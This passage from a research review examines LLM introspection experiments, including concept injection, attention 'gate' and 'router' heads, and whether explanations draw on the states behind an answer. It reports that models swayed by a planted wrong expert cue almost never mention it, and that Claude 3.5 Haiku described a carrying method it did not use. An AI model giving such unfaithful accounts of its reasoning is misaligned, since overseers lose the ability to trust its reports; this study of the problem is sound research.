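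This experiment does not isolate the cache, because Lindsey kept adding the vector while the model replied. The report could have come from the vector's effect at the positions where the model was writing its reply, rather than from state cached earlier. Lindsey counted only replies that reported an injected thought before naming it, so the model could not have inferred the thought from its own words.

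### Did the model mean to say it?

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the planet conversation, because the model has to judge an answer that already stands in the transcript:

1. The user shows the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter forces an unrelated answer, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

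Claude models usually say, correctly, that the forced word was an accident. Lindsey then added the vector for that word to the tokens of the sentence before the answer, and repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and adding the vector for a random other word did not produce the same change. Adding the matching vector to the user's later question had no similar effect either, so the concept had to be in the cells before the forced word.

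The verdict therefore depends on stored states, though it is less clear which ones. Lindsey suggests that an attention head compares the forced word with what the model had been about to say. But he added the vector to the sentence itself, so the stored sentence may simply have become associated with bread, which would make "bread" a sensible reply. He also measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't overwritten the words, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with something new. Adding the vector only in the column that would have predicted the answer would better test whether the model consults its earlier intention.

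When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it judged that reason too odd and withdrew the claim. So the cache affected the model's judgement about whether it had meant the answer, but didn't supply a true account of why.

The effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the concept slightly above the middle of the model. Injecting it about two thirds of the way up, which had worked best in the first experiment, had no effect here.

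That higher layer also worked when Lindsey injected a concept only on the tokens of an unrelated sentence. He asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about, and all the models he tested could do both at well above chance. Later columns can thus get either the written words or the concept from the same positions, depending on the question. Lindsey suggests that attention heads in lower layers may fetch the words and heads in higher layers may fetch the concept.

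### Taking the concept away before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their protocol around the cache. In the experiment described earlier, they injected a concept into a 64-layer Qwen model and removed the injection before asking about the concept. They had written the first turn of the conversation in advance, so the transcript was the same with and without the injection.

When they only asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. They then added a document to the prompt that combined janus's argument about the two information highways with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. The much-quoted rise from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent therefore compares the prompt without the document to the prompt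 with it, with a thought injected in both cases.

The document did more than make this model more inclined to say yes, since false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In another model, it had little effect except to increase that inclination. The table gives the accuracy of three models, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so chance is 50 per cent.

| Model | Layers | Without the document | With the document |
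|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did well until it read the document, after which it claimed an injection in 97 per cent of the trials that had none.

Other changes to the prompt mattered just as much. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 68 to 84 per cent when the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The best of these scores came when a page of meaningless Latin filler replaced the document. This vaguer question is also easier because a model could answer it correctly if the concept were merely active, without detecting that anything had changed. The model did about as well when the researchers falsely claimed to have retrained its weights as when they described the change truthfully, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done to it.

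### A "yes" that fades near the top

On the logit lens, "yes" emerges at about layer 48 of the 64-layer model, nears 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, and drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Without the document, the model then denies the injection, even though "yes" was the leading answer in its upper layers.

The two larger models also showed this fade, and Lederman and Mahowald found it in two even larger ones, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at trials in which the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection.

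One possible cause is that post-training teaches models to deny unusual inner states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test this, but they point to work by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. In that model, certain features produce "no" by default, and evidence of an injection has to suppress them before the model answers "yes". Weakening the model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives from 0 to 7.3 per cent. If the same happens in Qwen, the model can work out the right answer from a stored state at a later token and still not give that answer in its reply.

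Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. They listed nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. At layer 62, with the document in the prompt, the logit lens favoured the right number 99.7 per cent of the time for programming and 95.6 per cent for truth, but less than 1 per cent for cats and for bread. This difference is partly due to bias, because the model guessed programming or truth about three quarters of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Mutual information, which accounts for this bias, was 1.05 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for a model that always identified the concept.

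With the best of 24 prompts, the model reached 1.66 bits, but under that prompt it was no better than chance at detecting whether there had been an injection. Across the 24 prompts, detection and identification tended to rise together in this model, but not in the two larger ones.

### More "yes" to every question

An injection may make a model more likely to answer "yes" even if the model hasn't detected it. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into a sentence that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was reading and asked whether it had detected a thought there. They measured the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", before softmax. Without an injection the difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". The strongest injection in the lowest layer raised it by 3.19. Measured against the baseline without an injection, the model appeared to be 97.3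 per cent accurate.

The researchers then used the same injections with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and the difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. In this model, the injection pushed the answer towards "YES" whatever the question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for a general push towards "yes" by asking questions with obvious answers, and the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. But even a large push barely changes a probability that starts near zero. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent requires its score to rise by about 4.4 relative to the score for "no". When the answer is obviously "no", the same rise would take the probability of "yes" from 0.001 per cent to only about 0.08 per cent. On questions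 where the model was less sure, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points. A general push may therefore explain part of their result.

This probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. More importantly, Lederman and Mahowald compared ratios, which avoid the problem with small probabilities. In their models, an injection raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" for questions about injected thoughts and lowered it for ordinary questions whose answer was "no".

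Hahami and colleagues also designed a task that a general push cannot solve. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and wrote the beginning of the reply so that the model only had to supply the sentence's number. It was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. In another task, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and it reached 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Both results show that later columns read the altered cells, but not that the model could have said what was in them.

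### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how models produce such a report. They gave three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that token's label or "none". The researchers scored only the first word of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on.

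| Model | Layers | Named the right token | Said "none" when nothing was injected | Gate heads | Router heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 54% | 89% | layers 17–23 | two in layer 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 44% | 63% | layers 13–16 | one in layer 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 66% | 88% | layers 21–28 | two in layer 29 |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens. They somewhat overstate how well the models do, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that had been easiest to locate in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size didn't work, and neither did writing the concept's name in place of the token.

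The researchers then used activation patching on attention heads in the last column and selected 32 heads in the middle layers of each model. Giving these heads their outputs from a run with an injection made the model report a position even when there was nothing to report. When there was an injection, giving them their normal outputs made the model say "none" more often. Zou and colleagues call them gate heads because they control whether the model reports anything.

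One or two heads in a slightly higher layer, the router heads, mainly determine which position the model names. To separate the two roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with the injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from a run with the injection at another. The models named the token from the router heads' run in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the token from the gate heads' run in 3 to 5 per cent.

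Giving the router heads the right position did not fully restore the report when the gate heads had their normal outputs. So a column can read where the change is and still answer "none". This may be related to the fading "yes" in the larger models, though nobody has shown that the same heads are involved.

The router heads attend to the token right after the altered one, rather than to the altered token itself. The later token's column already contains some information copied from the altered token. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different token, the models most often named that token instead.

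Zou and colleagues also asked why models locate some concepts better than others. A gate head's attention score for position t changes when the injection alters the stored key k(t), the later column's query q, or both. With a prime for the values in the injected run, the change is:

- Δs(t) = [Δk(t)·q′ + k(t)·Δq] / √d

The Δk term comes from the altered cell, and the Δq term comes from the change in the column that reads it. Removing the Δk term reduced accuracy more than removing the Δq term. The same was true of the stored values, so the altered cells contribute most to accuracy.

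The concepts that models located well changed the keys only slightly more than the others did. The main change in the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but the query responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. How well a model can report a stored state thus seems to depend more on whether its attention heads are tuned to that kind of state than on how strong the state is.

### Does a late injection come too late?

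In the experiments of Hahami and colleagues, only injections in the lowest layers worked. The 88 per cent came from layer 2, counting from 0. At layer 4 the best figure they report is 65 per cent, and from layer 11 upwards the model did no better than chance. They attribute this to injections in higher layers leaving too few layers for the answer to form. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 heads in the next layer attended more to the right sentence than to the others, but the logit lens showed the right number emerging only gradually, over 10 to 15 layers, while the disturbance faded.

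That would be direct evidence that remaining depth limits what a model can report, but the layer counts don't support it. Their layer 11 is the twelfth of 32, so a later column can read the altered state in the thirteenth layer and still has 19 full layers left. If 10 to 15 are enough, the model should have succeeded.

The strength of the injection may be part of the reason. Hahami and colleagues used vectors of length 1, multiplied by the same set of strengths α at every layer. Because of normalisation, the effect depends on the injected vector's length relative to the hidden state's, α/‖h‖. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers because each layer adds to them. If a state's length grows from 5 to 25, an injection with α = 5 falls from 100 to 20 per cent of that length. The results they highlight fit this, with strengths of 2 in the lowest two layers, 5 in the next two and 8 at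 layer 4. But they also tried strengths of up to 20, so low relative strength may not be the only reason.

Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling each injection to the length of the hidden state. Their results for the same Llama model suggest another reason. The heads that read the altered cells are in layers 13 to 17, so they can't read a state that first appears in layer 20, even though a later column still has 11 full layers left to run. Models may have failed on some two-hop questions for the same reason.

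Experiments on other models have succeeded with injections at much higher layers. Lindsey's forced-word test worked best slightly above the middle of Opus 4.1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected into the middle third of their model, but at 22 layers at once, so the lowest of these layers may have produced most of the effect.

Lederman and Mahowald injected vectors at one layer at a time. They did not cut the vectors to a fixed length, so the vectors' size should roughly keep pace with the growth of the hidden states. In Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, the model reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of trials at layer 30 but only 3.6 per cent at layer 80. A state that appears near the top does seem hard to report. The layer where this difficulty begins differs a lot between models and tasks, so Hahami's result for one small model doesn't establish a general depth limit.

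### Noticing a thought without naming it

In another test, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen3-235B while it read the question, then either stopped at the end of the user's turn or kept injecting it through the reply. The model reported an injected thought about equally often in both cases. But with injections at layers 50 to 90, it mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection stopped before the reply. At layers 20 to 40, there was no significant difference.

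For the upper half of the model, most correct names therefore seem to come from the vector acting on the words as the model writes them. Something in the cache was enough for the model to say that it had noticed a thought, but rarely enough for it to name the thought correctly. This also makes the 20 per cent from Lindsey's first experiment harder to interpret, because the vector stayed on throughout the reply and his best layer was also in the upper half, although in a different model.

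The wrong names support this reading. Of 4,733 wrong guesses by Qwen, about 75 per cent were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess. If the models had been reading the concept imprecisely, their wrong guesses would probably have been related to it in meaning. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses came about 15 words in when the injection was at layer 20, and about 43 words in when it was at layer 35.

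In another test, the researchers forced the name of the concept into the model's earlier turn, so that it answered the instructions with "Bread." instead of "Ok." This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. In Qwen, naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and noticing by up to 11.4. Neither model ever claimed an injection when the word was present but nothing had been injected.

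The detection rates should be interpreted with some caution. Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in 4.3 to 31.7 per cent of trials with one, depending on the layer, and in none of 50 trials without one. But when the researchers asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. Even at layer 30, where it clearly reported injections in itself more often, a strong injection led it to claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands.

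Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a model cannot pick the right number from a shuffled list unless something about the concept has survived in the cache. Lederman and Mahowald accept that it survives but doubt that the model recognises it as an injected thought. For explanations, it may matter more whether the model is given candidates to choose from. A user who asks "Why did you choose (B)?" leaves the model to come up with the cause by itself, as in the experiment where Qwen guessed "apple", while asking "Did the expert's opinion influence you?" supplies a candidate, as the list of nine concepts did.

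### Is noticing a disturbance introspection?

Critics argue that a model isn't observing its own states if it can tell only that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something that the input alone doesn't reveal, and it must come from a representation of another internal state. Injection experiments meet the first condition by design. To illustrate the second, Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain length. The rule would often be right, but nobody would call it self-observation.

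In the usual experiment, every trial with an injection is also a trial with an unusual state, so a correct "yes" could be a response to either. To separate these explanations, researchers added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often called these prompts injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the prompts from injections.

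Zou and colleagues respond that noticing an internal change is a form of introspective access, as long as the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through the model's own text and isn't a direct translation of the state into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that a manipulative prompt also changes hidden states, so a model that mistakes this change for an injection may have read its states correctly and been wrong only about their cause. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. They claim only that these experiments give no evidence of such monitoring, and they seem to be right about that.

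The models' mistake matters more for explanations than the dispute over the word, because an answer to "why?" mainly has to identify the source of an influence. When a visible sentence had influenced the models, they reported an influence but often attributed it to the wrong source. A prompt that pushes a model towards a concept is much like the sentence about the expert, which pushes it towards (B).

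The results also vary with the prompt's wording, and nobody can yet explain why. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' experiments, but it reached 79 to 94 per cent accuracy in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' when the prompt included a document, even one about gardening.

### From injected states to ordinary ones

In the experiments where the injection stopped before the question, both runs had the same transcript, but their answers or upper-layer activations still differed. Later tokens must therefore have read something from the cache that wasn't in the text. This shows that a model has some way to access its earlier states besides rereading its words.

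It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary conversations, partly because the injected states are so unusual. Lindsey suspects that models detect them by comparing their activity with what the context would predict. Such a comparison would not detect the expert's influence on the planet answer, because a model that has just read that an expert favours (B) should have states that lean towards (B).

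Researchers also choose the layer and strength at which an injection works best, and most tell the model that it may receive one. Lindsey left out this explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual. An injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign that the model had detected the injected concept.

Failures to report an injected state don't carry over directly to natural states either. Models don't encounter injected vectors during training, but they process their own states all the time. If reporting depends on how well the heads are tuned to a state, as Zou and colleagues found, a model might read some of its natural states more easily than an artificial one of the same strength.

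The larger gap is that an injected concept is not a reason for anything the model has said. A model only has to find one state and name it to report "bread", but to explain why it chose B, it has to find the expert's opinion and also establish that the opinion changed its choice. Lindsey's forced-word experiment is the only one of these in which the model had to relate a stored state to an answer, and the model invented the reason.

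## When asked why, does the model use the states behind its answer?

A model that gives a reason for its answer may have found that reason in its cache, but it could also have got it elsewhere. In the planet conversation, the explanation can draw on four sources:

1. **The visible text.** The user's message says that an expert favours (B), and every later column can read that sentence.
2. **Stored states.** The cells of columns 1 to 81 may hold traces of how the expert's opinion moved the model from (A) to (B).
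3. **A fresh derivation.** The model can work through the planet question again while it processes "Why did you choose (B)?" and report what it finds this time.
4. **General knowledge of how people justify such answers.** Many texts explain why a planet has a short day, and most of them say that it spins fast.

A later column reads even the visible text through stored cells, so the useful distinction is whether the explanation depends on something the model worked out while producing its answer or only on the meaning of the text.

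The transcript doesn't show which source the model used. "Because Saturn spins very fast" could be a true report if the model had recalled Saturn's speed at column 81, but it could also come from a second attempt at the question or from the usual way of explaining short days. Even "I was torn between Jupiter and Saturn" might mean only that the two planets were close in the second attempt.

A model can also explain its answer correctly without using the stored states. It can work through the same question again, and because its weights haven't changed, it will often reach the same answer for the same reasons.

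In some experiments, a model could make correct reports about its hidden states from the text alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined work in which researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, then shown the model some examples and asked it to assign new sentences to the groups. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did this fairly well, but a simple classifier given only the vectors looked up for the words did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues made groups that still depended on hidden states but no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the model did hardly better than if it had always named the larger group.

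### An expert whom the explanation leaves out

The planet example takes its set-up from Eftekharizadeh's study, the most direct attempt so far to test whether an explanation uses the states behind an answer. Eftekharizadeh put one sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always wrong. Each model answered every question with and without the sentence, so the difference measures how much the sentence changed its answers.

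Without the sentence, three of the four models chose that wrong option about 22 per cent of the time. Adding the sentence raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned the expert when they explained the answer.

| Model | Rise in the named wrong answer | Explanations that attribute the answer to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
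| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

Eftekharizadeh got these explanations by writing the expert's option into the prompt as the model's answer and adding "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The model continued for up to 48 tokens. A program searched the replies for references to the expert, and Eftekharizadeh read every hit. A wider search of all 8,464 explanations found eight that the program had missed, and the token limit had cut off seven of those just before the word for the expert. The rates are therefore reliable for short explanations, but longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

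The expert's sentence was in the prompt, so late arrival or a gap in the cache can't explain why the models left it out. The models may not have inferred that the sentence influenced the answer, or they may have explained the answer in the usual way, by arguing from the content of the question.

Because the answer was forced, some explanations justified a choice that the model hadn't made. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7 per cent of explanations on questions where it had resisted the expert, and in 3.1 per cent where it had followed the expert. Eftekharizadeh describes this as voiced disagreement and does not try to explain it. Another possibility is that a model with no reason of its own for an answer is more likely to take a reason from the text. The other two models for which Eftekharizadeh gives this comparison showed no such difference.

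A model can use information without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh also ran three tests inside the models. Each test can produce a number that looks like evidence of such use even when the model isn't using the identity of the expert's option, so each has a control meant to show what the number would be in that case.

All three tests measure the effect on the first word after "Because". Let p be the model's probabilities for that word in the normal run, p* the probabilities after the researcher has altered an internal state, and p′ the probabilities when the expert's sentence names a different wrong option. The transport and erasure tests below use this scale:

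- effect: Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩

Here u is the change in the log probabilities when the expert names the other option, and the brackets stand for the dot product. A Δ of 0 means the alteration had no effect in the direction of u, and a Δ of 1 means it had as much effect as changing the expert's sentence.

### Looking for the parts that carry the cue

The first test, component attribution, is used to find the parts of the model that carry the expert's influence. A researcher alters one component at a time, such as an attention head, and ranks the components by how much of the influence each accounts for. If a few account for most of it, researchers often conclude that they have found the route the influence takes through the model.

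In Qwen3-1.7B, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the effect that a different, more explicit cue had on the model's answer. That was 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind in the same layers recovered.

For the explanation, the top 24 components did 2.42 times as well as random ones on one set of questions. On a separate set, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the threshold of 2 that Eftekharizadeh set in advance. The effect was also too small relative to its variation between questions, with a ratio of 0.57 when 2 was required.

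The expert's choice also had very little influence on the explanation's first word, whose probabilities changed by a KL divergence of only 0.074 when the expert named a different option. With a signal this weak, the ranking may mostly pick out components that the model needs to write any fluent text. The method's success was also fragile. When Eftekharizadeh scored the answer run over all its tokens instead of at one position, the ratio dropped from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced the whole effect.

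### Moving the decision into the explanation

The second test, transport, is a form of activation patching. Eftekharizadeh took the states of components involved in the decision and inserted them into the run that produces the explanation.

In the first attempt, with 40 questions and Qwen3-1.7B, the inserted states moved the explanation by 0.194, almost a fifth of the effect of changing the expert's sentence. But states from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. One can split these two effects into a part that any inserted state produces and a part that depends on the cue:

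- shared part: G = (Δ_X + Δ_X′) / 2
- cue-specific part: C = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X) / 2

The values 0.194 and 0.189 give a shared part of about 0.19 and a cue-specific part of about −0.003. The inserted states therefore changed the explanation by about the same amount whichever option the expert had named.

The large shared part came from a mistake in aligning the prompts. Removing the expert's sentence had shortened one of them, so states from that sentence ended up at the positions of words in the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected this by replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length. The difference between the two cues was then −0.0017, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to +0.022.

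Eftekharizadeh says in the main text that the shared part of the corrected result is clearly different from zero, but the appendix gives it as −0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.035. The corrected patch may therefore not have moved the explanation at all. As another check, Eftekharizadeh used a run in which the expert recommended "(Z)", an option that didn't exist. This produced a shared part about ten times as large, −0.053, and still almost no cue-specific part.

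The test rules out a large cue-specific effect from the states that Eftekharizadeh moved, but it could have missed an effect about 2 per cent as large as the natural one. It covered only one model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and Eftekharizadeh stopped it after these 40 questions, as the plan required when a method failed at that stage.

### Erasing the expert from one cell

For the third and most detailed test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the hidden state that represents which option the expert named. The hidden state for question i, when the expert names option c, is treated as a sum:

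- h(i, c) = α(i) + β(c) + ε

The term α(i) depends on the question, β(c) depends on the option the expert named, and ε is the remainder. Subtracting the states for two cues on the same question cancels α(i) and leaves β(c′) − β(c) plus noise. Eftekharizadeh estimated these differences from four fifths of the questions, scaled each to length 1 to get a direction v, and used v on the remaining fifth.

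The estimates predicted the differences between states very well, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The identity of the expert's option was therefore clearly stored. To find out whether the explanation used it, Eftekharizadeh made two kinds of edit:

- erase: h becomes h − ⟨h, v⟩v
- replace: h becomes h + (⟨h′, v⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩)v

The first edit removes the component along v. The second replaces that component with its value in h′, the state from a run in which the expert names the other option. Both edits apply at the last token before the answer, position 81 in the planet conversation, so later columns can read the change only from the cache.

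Eftekharizadeh compared each edit with two control edits. One uses a random direction that matches the overall spread of the hidden states. The other uses a direction estimated like v, but after scrambling the labels for which option the expert named. A model passes if the edit along v has an effect clearly different from zero, and the control reproduces less than half of that effect even at the upper end of its 95 per cent interval. The control's effect must also stay within a tenth of the natural effect.

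The table gives the effects as a percentage of what changing the expert's sentence does.

| Model | Layers | Edited layer | Erase | Replace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 3 | 0.00% | −0.02% | no clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 2 | 0.00% | 0.01% | replacing has a clear but tiny effect, fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 2 | 0.28% | 0.00% | scrambled labels reproduce most of the effect |
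| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2 | −0.06% | 0.05% | passes on replacement |

Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect in the study, but the direction with scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect with edits of about the same size. The random direction had a clearly smaller effect, so with that control alone Eftekharizadeh might have concluded that the explanation used the stored cue.

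But the scrambled control may be too strict. Scrambling changes only the labels, so the resulting direction is still a weighted sum of real differences between cues. It can contain some information about which option the expert named, and a model that used that information might respond to the scrambled direction too. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the estimate compares, and calls the result a stress test that does not isolate the cue's identity. The result shows that the effect isn't specific to the pair of options being compared, but the effect may still depend on the expert's opinion in some looser way.

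### The model that passed

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, met all the conditions when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue component. The result held against both controls and in all three repetitions with new random controls. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass but gives two reasons to doubt that the explanation used the expert's identity.

The first is the size of the edits. All the directions have length 1, but an edit changes the state only by as much as the state differs along that direction. The real cue edit was about three times as large as the one with scrambled labels and twelve times as large as the random one, and a larger edit may have a larger effect whatever it represents.

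The scrambled edits were 36 to 39 per cent as large as the cue edit and produced 16 to 23 per cent of its effect. If effects grow in proportion to size, scrambled edits as large as the cue edit would have produced roughly half of its effect. That is close to the threshold, so the model might not have passed if the edits had been of equal size.

The other doubt arises because the answer is forced. Suppose the answer stays at (B) while the expert's choice changes from (B) to (C). This changes both which option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer. A model that only compares the expert's choice with the answer would react to this change, even if it had no access to what caused the answer.

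The effect was also very small, about 0.05% of an already weak influence. Erasing the direction should have removed that influence, but it had no clear effect in the same model. An earlier test with 60 questions had shown an effect, but it disappeared in the final test with 340.

### What an edit at layer 3 can reveal

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the study has not established that explanations use the states behind the answer, but stresses that it has not ruled this out either. These tests could miss a state's influence, for example if several positions carry it together or if no single direction represents it.

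The layer rule makes the third test look even less decisive. In the planet conversation, an edit at layer 3 changes a single cell in the opening bracket's column and what the column builds on it. But from layer 4 upwards, the column can reread the expert's sentence from the unedited columns before it and restore much of what the edit removed. Later columns can also read that sentence directly. The effect would therefore probably be close to zero even if the explanation relied heavily on what column 81 computed in its middle layers.

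The decision probably forms well above layer 3, since in Li's experiments the conclusion became readable only about a third of the way up the model. At layers 2 and 3, the hidden state mainly represents what the expert said and, to a much lesser extent, how the model interpreted it. Eftekharizadeh tested the direction only on the explanation, so it isn't clear whether the same edit would have changed the answer.

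Eftekharizadeh chose these layers because the expert's option was easiest to recover there, and fixed that rule before looking at any effect on the explanation. This protects against trying many layers and reporting the one that happens to work. However, the rule favours layers that still represent the words of the prompt almost literally. In Qwen3-8B, the option was also fairly easy to recover at layer 12 of 36 (R² = 0.80), so a later test could fix a middle layer in advance and keep the same protection.

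The edits also rarely changed what the models wrote. Depending on the model, the written explanation's score was exactly the same with and without the edit in about 97 to more than 99 per cent of the comparisons. The models always chose the most probable word, so a shift in the probabilities changed the text only if it made a different word the most probable.

### A sum explained by the school method

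The expert's influence is visible in the prompt, so a model can find the right explanation by reading. But when a model adds two numbers without writing out the steps, the text doesn't show its method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study that found the planned "rabbit", traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59.

The model followed two paths at once. One used the rough sizes of the numbers and estimated a sum of around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and computed that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

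When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. This is partly close to what happened, because the model did use the last digits. But the researchers found no carrying step, and the explanation left out the rough estimate.

This explanation most likely comes from the model's general knowledge. Many texts describe how to carry a one, but probably very few describe adding by combining a rough estimate with the last digit. Training rewarded correct sums and human-like explanations separately, so the model's explanation need not match the method it used.

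This example is stronger in one way than the missing mention of the expert, because the model gave a false account of its method instead of only leaving out a cause. But it is weaker evidence about the cache, because comparing the traced method with the description doesn't show whether any stored state influenced the words. The rough sum and the last digit may well have been stored where later columns could read them. The model may also have taken the question as a request for a way to do the sum. To test whether the stored estimate affects the explanation, a researcher could change it after the answer, keep the "95" in the transcript, and see whether the explanation changes.

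Even with some access to its own processing, the model would have to find both paths and recognise them as steps in an addition. The school method, by contrast, already fits the sum and answer in the text.

### Explanations that shift with behaviour

Training can bring explanations closer to what a model does. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict how their own answers would change if a cue were removed. In their main task, a question comes with a line such as "Hint: A", and the model says whether its answer would stay the same without the hint or change to a particular letter. For the planet question, the right reply would be that the answer would change to (A) without the expert.

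This is a narrower task than explaining an answer freely, but it has a correct solution, which the researchers can find by removing the hint and seeing what the model does. With a few examples in the prompt but no training, Qwen3-8B got only 14 to 18 per cent of its predictions right across three tasks.

The training labels described how the original model behaved. The model's behaviour changed during training, so some of the labels became wrong. The researchers limited this drift by penalising answers that differed from the original ones.

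The trained model's predictions then fitted its current behaviour (about 88 per cent) better than the behaviour in its labels (about 78.5 per cent). Where the two differed, the predictions matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its predictions fitted the old labels better.

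To check whether the new behaviour was easier to predict, the researchers trained another copy of the original model to predict the trained model's behaviour. This copy was right 78.5 per cent of the time, less often than the trained model was when predicting itself.

The coupling also held for behaviour the model had never seen explained. The researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences while training it to make predictions only for ordinary questions. In 90.5 per cent of cases, it then correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its nonsense answers. A model trained to make the same kind of predictions, but not taught the nonsense answers, did no better than chance at predicting the first model's behaviour.

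### One change, two effects

Guo and colleagues then looked for this link inside the model. They made pairs of prompts with the same hint, one where removing it would change the answer and one where it wouldn't. They copied hidden states from one prompt to the other, for one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and the prediction:

- normalised change = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

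The state is copied from the source prompt into the target prompt. A value of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and 1 means it had the full effect of switching to the source prompt.

In the model trained with the penalty, the copies that moved the answer most also tended to move the prediction most (r = 0.89). The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and about 0.20 in the untrained model. All three models processed the same text for both tasks, so the shared text alone can't explain the high correlation. Training seems to have made the predictions depend on much of the same computation as the answers.

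To make its prediction, the model also has to work out the answer it would give without the hint, and the link was weaker for that answer. The two effects went together when the researchers copied from a prompt where the answer would change to one where it wouldn't, but they found no link in the other direction and don't know why. This measurement is noisier because the copied positions don't contain the same text in both prompts.

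Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model uses the states behind its finished answer to explain it. The researchers copied states into the question, which comes before both the answer and the prediction, and obtained the answer and prediction in separate runs. A model could pass this test by working through the question again with the same layers. If a researcher changed the cells of "shortest" in the planet question to represent "longest", the answer would change, and so would a fresh derivation made without using the earlier answer.

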